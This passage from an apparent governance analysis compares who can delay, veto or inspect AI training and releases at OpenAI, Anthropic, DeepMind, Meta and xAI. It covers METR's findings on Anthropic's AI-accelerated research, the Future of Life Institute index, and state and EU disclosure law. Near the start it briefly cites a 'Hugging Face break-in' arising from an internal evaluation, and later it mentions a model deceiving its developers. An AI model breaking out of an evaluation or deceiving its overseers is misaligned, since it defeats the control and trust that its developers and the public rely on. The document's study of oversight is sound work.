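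The committee's independence is also limited. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. The Foundation chooses its own directors, so those who could replace the committee were almost the same people who supervised the business. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, and a long halt could reduce the value of the shares that fund this promise.

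The conditions are also better suited to preventing misuse than accidents, because the strongest step they include is halting a release. The Hugging Face break-in came from an internal evaluation, before any release to halt. A committee meant to prevent accidents needs equally explicit power over training and internal use.

### How control of Anthropic works

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly. That status gives its directors a defence if shareholders sue them for putting safety before profit, but it does not oblige them to put safety first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance profit against that purpose, so someone harmed by an accident could not sue on that ground. OpenAI Group's directors have a stricter duty on paper, since they are not allowed to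 weigh profit against safety at all.

The real control is in the shares. Anthropic described five classes of them in its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial value to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
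| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

There is only one Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, even if the other three and every other shareholder disagree.

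The founders can't use their 50.1% share to choose or dismiss the directors elected by the trust. Suppose the board has nine directors (an invented number) and the trust elects five. The founders can decide who gets the other four seats, but the trust's five directors can outvote those four, and the board can stop a training run or replace the chief executive. The trust cannot do either itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to act or replace the ones who refused.

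The trust is meant to have five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, so the founders cannot simply appoint friendlier members. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the trust's original rules let large majorities of shareholders change the arrangement. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

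The employees' role matters because OpenAI's staff reversed a decision that their board had the legal power to make. Anthropic appears to have given its employees part of that power in writing. Many of them care about safety, and in 2026 some publicly asked for a slower pace. But many also own shares that, unlike Class E, have financial value, and a long delay could make those shares worth less. Nobody knows whether safety or money would matter more to employees in a real dispute.

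Founder control can also end. International Business Times reports that if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares and pays nothing for them. If four founders left, founder control would continue, and two of the remaining three could presumably direct the 50.1%.

Once the transition ends, the trust would still choose most directors, and the founders and employees would lose their special votes. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used this arrangement to make hostile takeovers harder, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Even if someone who did not share Anthropic's mission gained control of the trust's shares,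 the directors would have to follow the rules on public benefit.

The trust therefore becomes strongest after most of the founders have gone. Until then, the founders and employees can together stop it from acting against the founders. The 90 days and the transition add up to about 18 months, a long time in a field where labs release stronger models every few months.

### The case for and against founder control

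The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic told investors its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance. The founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI together in 2020. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so greed is less likely to decide a close question. Sharing control among seven people is also safer than giving it to one, as long as the seven sometimes disagree.

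Anthropic's founders and trust can stop impatient shareholders from voting out directors who delay a popular model. But the rules that give them this power also weaken shareholders who want more caution, so protecting founders from shareholders makes a company safer only if the founders are more careful. The Straits Times cites Meta, which for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

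Mowshowitz objects that the founders will run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. He also thinks the trust looks like a good corporate oversight body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Five sensible people without technical staff could easily notice a scandal or a conflict of interest, but they might not see that a safety case relied on a weak test.

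The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard also reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Narasimhan presumably knows a good deal about deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but he and Liddell depend on others for evidence about the models. Unless they have their own advisers, most of that evidence will come from the managers they are supposed to check.

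On balance, Anthropic's structure protects careful managers from investors very well, but it protects the public from careless managers much less well, because the trust must act through other people and the founders may be able to overrule it. Anthropic could reduce this weakness by letting the trust or the safety committee halt a training run temporarily, say for 30 days, while the full board reviewed the evidence. The trust could then act on a serious warning without starting a dispute over who runs the company.

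### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board. They then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

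A safety researcher at Google DeepMind can take an objection to one of its two internal councils. Those councils answer to executives, first at the laboratory and then at Google's parent, Alphabet, where the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes. Alphabet earns most of its money elsewhere, so it could afford to delay a release more easily than a company that sells only AI, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommended that the company make this authority clear, appoint an executive responsible for risk and submit to an independent audit.

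Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board cannot overrule him for long. In 2026 Meta was developing a way for employees to report breaches of its safety framework anonymously. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, all inside the company. The Future of Life Institute found the policy reasonable on paper, but criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

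xAI has fewer checks still. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its founding, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, though it went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, and the rocket company's own share sale left power concentrated with him. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. If xAI's staff object to a launch, they have to persuade Musk.

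### What METR found inside Anthropic

The main argument for outside evaluators is that directors can judge a training run only as well as their information allows. METR gave two useful examples at Anthropic in 2026.

The first was a review of how Anthropic's February risk report assessed the risk from models that automate AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude for the results to be much use in judging overall risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR kept these criticisms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, even after allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

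METR then got much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October it examined internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published the results on 5 November. Its main measure came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number:

acceleration = monthly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ monthly rise before October 2025

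METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. The tests used are easy to score, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

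METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2. People still led the research and mostly used the models as assistants. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident about this either.

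METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published for one of its released models, because METR had access to newer, unreleased Anthropic models and could include them. Three of these had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

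The study also showed why METR was right to distrust the staff survey. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If those answers reflected the company's overall progress, it would have been moving far faster than METR's index showed. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because a person can finish individual tasks faster without speeding up the whole company by as much.

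METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. That pace affects how long safety researchers have to prepare for the next model, so the correction is good evidence for giving outside evaluators access to internal data.

### What an evaluator cannot do

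Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what had caused the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

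The second reason is a good one, because a report that helped every lab speed up would defeat its own purpose. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and they can't tell which deletions protected the public and which protected Anthropic. A second group of evaluators could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether they agreed with it. The trust and the board's safety committee should also get the full version directly from METR, not through management.

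METR can also disagree with a company about whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Only Anthropic can decide what happens under its policy.

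METR's 11-week study is separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. Anthropic has chosen those evaluators from METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. With access close to an employee's, they should be able to follow work as it happens instead of asking for documents afterwards. SecureBio works mostly on misuse, so most of the work on accidents falls to METR. A few people from one nonprofit cannot watch everything at a large lab, so they will have to choose which training runs and safety claims to examine, and Anthropic should not make that choice for them.

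Embedded evaluators can inspect and warn, but they cannot stop a training run, and they need the company's permission to work inside it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the labs give it access to their models and free use of them for its research. Depending on that access gives METR a reason to avoid offending the labs. Its published criticisms suggest it has resisted that pressure so far, though outsiders cannot see any criticisms it chose not to make.

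A good contract would fix the evaluators' term in advance, so that the lab could not end it after a bad finding. It would let them speak to directors without a manager present and publish a short statement that the lab could not edit. The statement would cover only whether they had seen what they asked for and whether they agreed with the lab's assessment, so it need not reveal anything that would help a rival.

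### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses labs from the outside twice a year. For its July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then across areas. The table gives the results for five of the companies. The last column contains the institute's own rating of each company's whistleblowing policy.

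| | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | 1.0 |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The large gaps between companies are probably real, but smaller ones mean little. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02.

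The governance grade is also less relevant to control than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing and only one is about the company's structure. For Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute reused a description from 2025, and the experts saw it months before the founders' 50.1% share became public. Anthropic's B is therefore almost no evidence of whether anyone could overrule its founders.

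The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say. It therefore has trouble distinguishing a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit companies that let users download and modify their models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also campaigns on AI, and this affects the indicators. One credits companies for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another credits them for answering the institute's own survey. Neither is strong evidence of how a company handles a researcher's objection to a launch that a manager wants.

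Even so, the index compares companies on the same questions, and no lab can edit its grade or end its contract, advantages that embedded evaluators can't easily match. A board could respond to a low grade by asking for an explanation, which an evaluator with access could then check.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Lawmakers have so far mostly required labs to disclose information. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are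 important for accident risk because the public may know nothing about an internal model.

The law also lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published framework, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. But Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty matters mainly because the violation would be public and could support other lawsuits. A lab can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

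New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois has passed a law with whistleblower protections like California's. When an employee internally reports a serious danger, both states require the developer to send that employee monthly updates on the investigation. None of these laws gives a state official a general power to stop a training run.

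The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's latest rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It would find it much harder to prevent an accident during training in California, since leaving the European market would not stop the training.

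The clearest example of an outsider delaying a release came from the American government, which acted without using any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the government had had time to assess it.

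The government was therefore able to delay two of the leading labs at short notice. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so they suit the risk that someone will misuse a model better than the risk that a model will deceive its developers. The government also acted case by case, and nobody knows whether it would do the same for an accident risk, or under another president.

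### Who can delay, veto, inspect or advise

In the table, a veto means the power to stop a decision, while a delay only postpones it.

| Body | Strongest power | Main limit | Who can remove or override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Management makes the decision | OpenAI's management |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Veto a release | No equally explicit power over training | The Foundation's board |
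| Anthropic's board | Veto training or release | Relies heavily on management for information | The trust for most seats, the founders for the rest |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace most of the board | Cannot halt a project or dismiss the chief executive itself | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Review and advise | No clear power to halt a release alone | Google's executives |
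| Safety staff at Meta and xAI | Advise | No independent body above management | Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at xAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Inspect and advise | The lab controls their access | The lab |
| Future of Life Institute | Advise, through public grades | Sees mostly public information | No lab |
| California and, from 2027, New York | Inspect reports and seek penalties | No general power to stop training | State lawmakers and courts |
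| European Commission | Inspect, fine and veto sales in Europe | Little control over training elsewhere | EU lawmakers and courts |
| American government | Delay a release | Has acted case by case, over misuse | Congress and courts |
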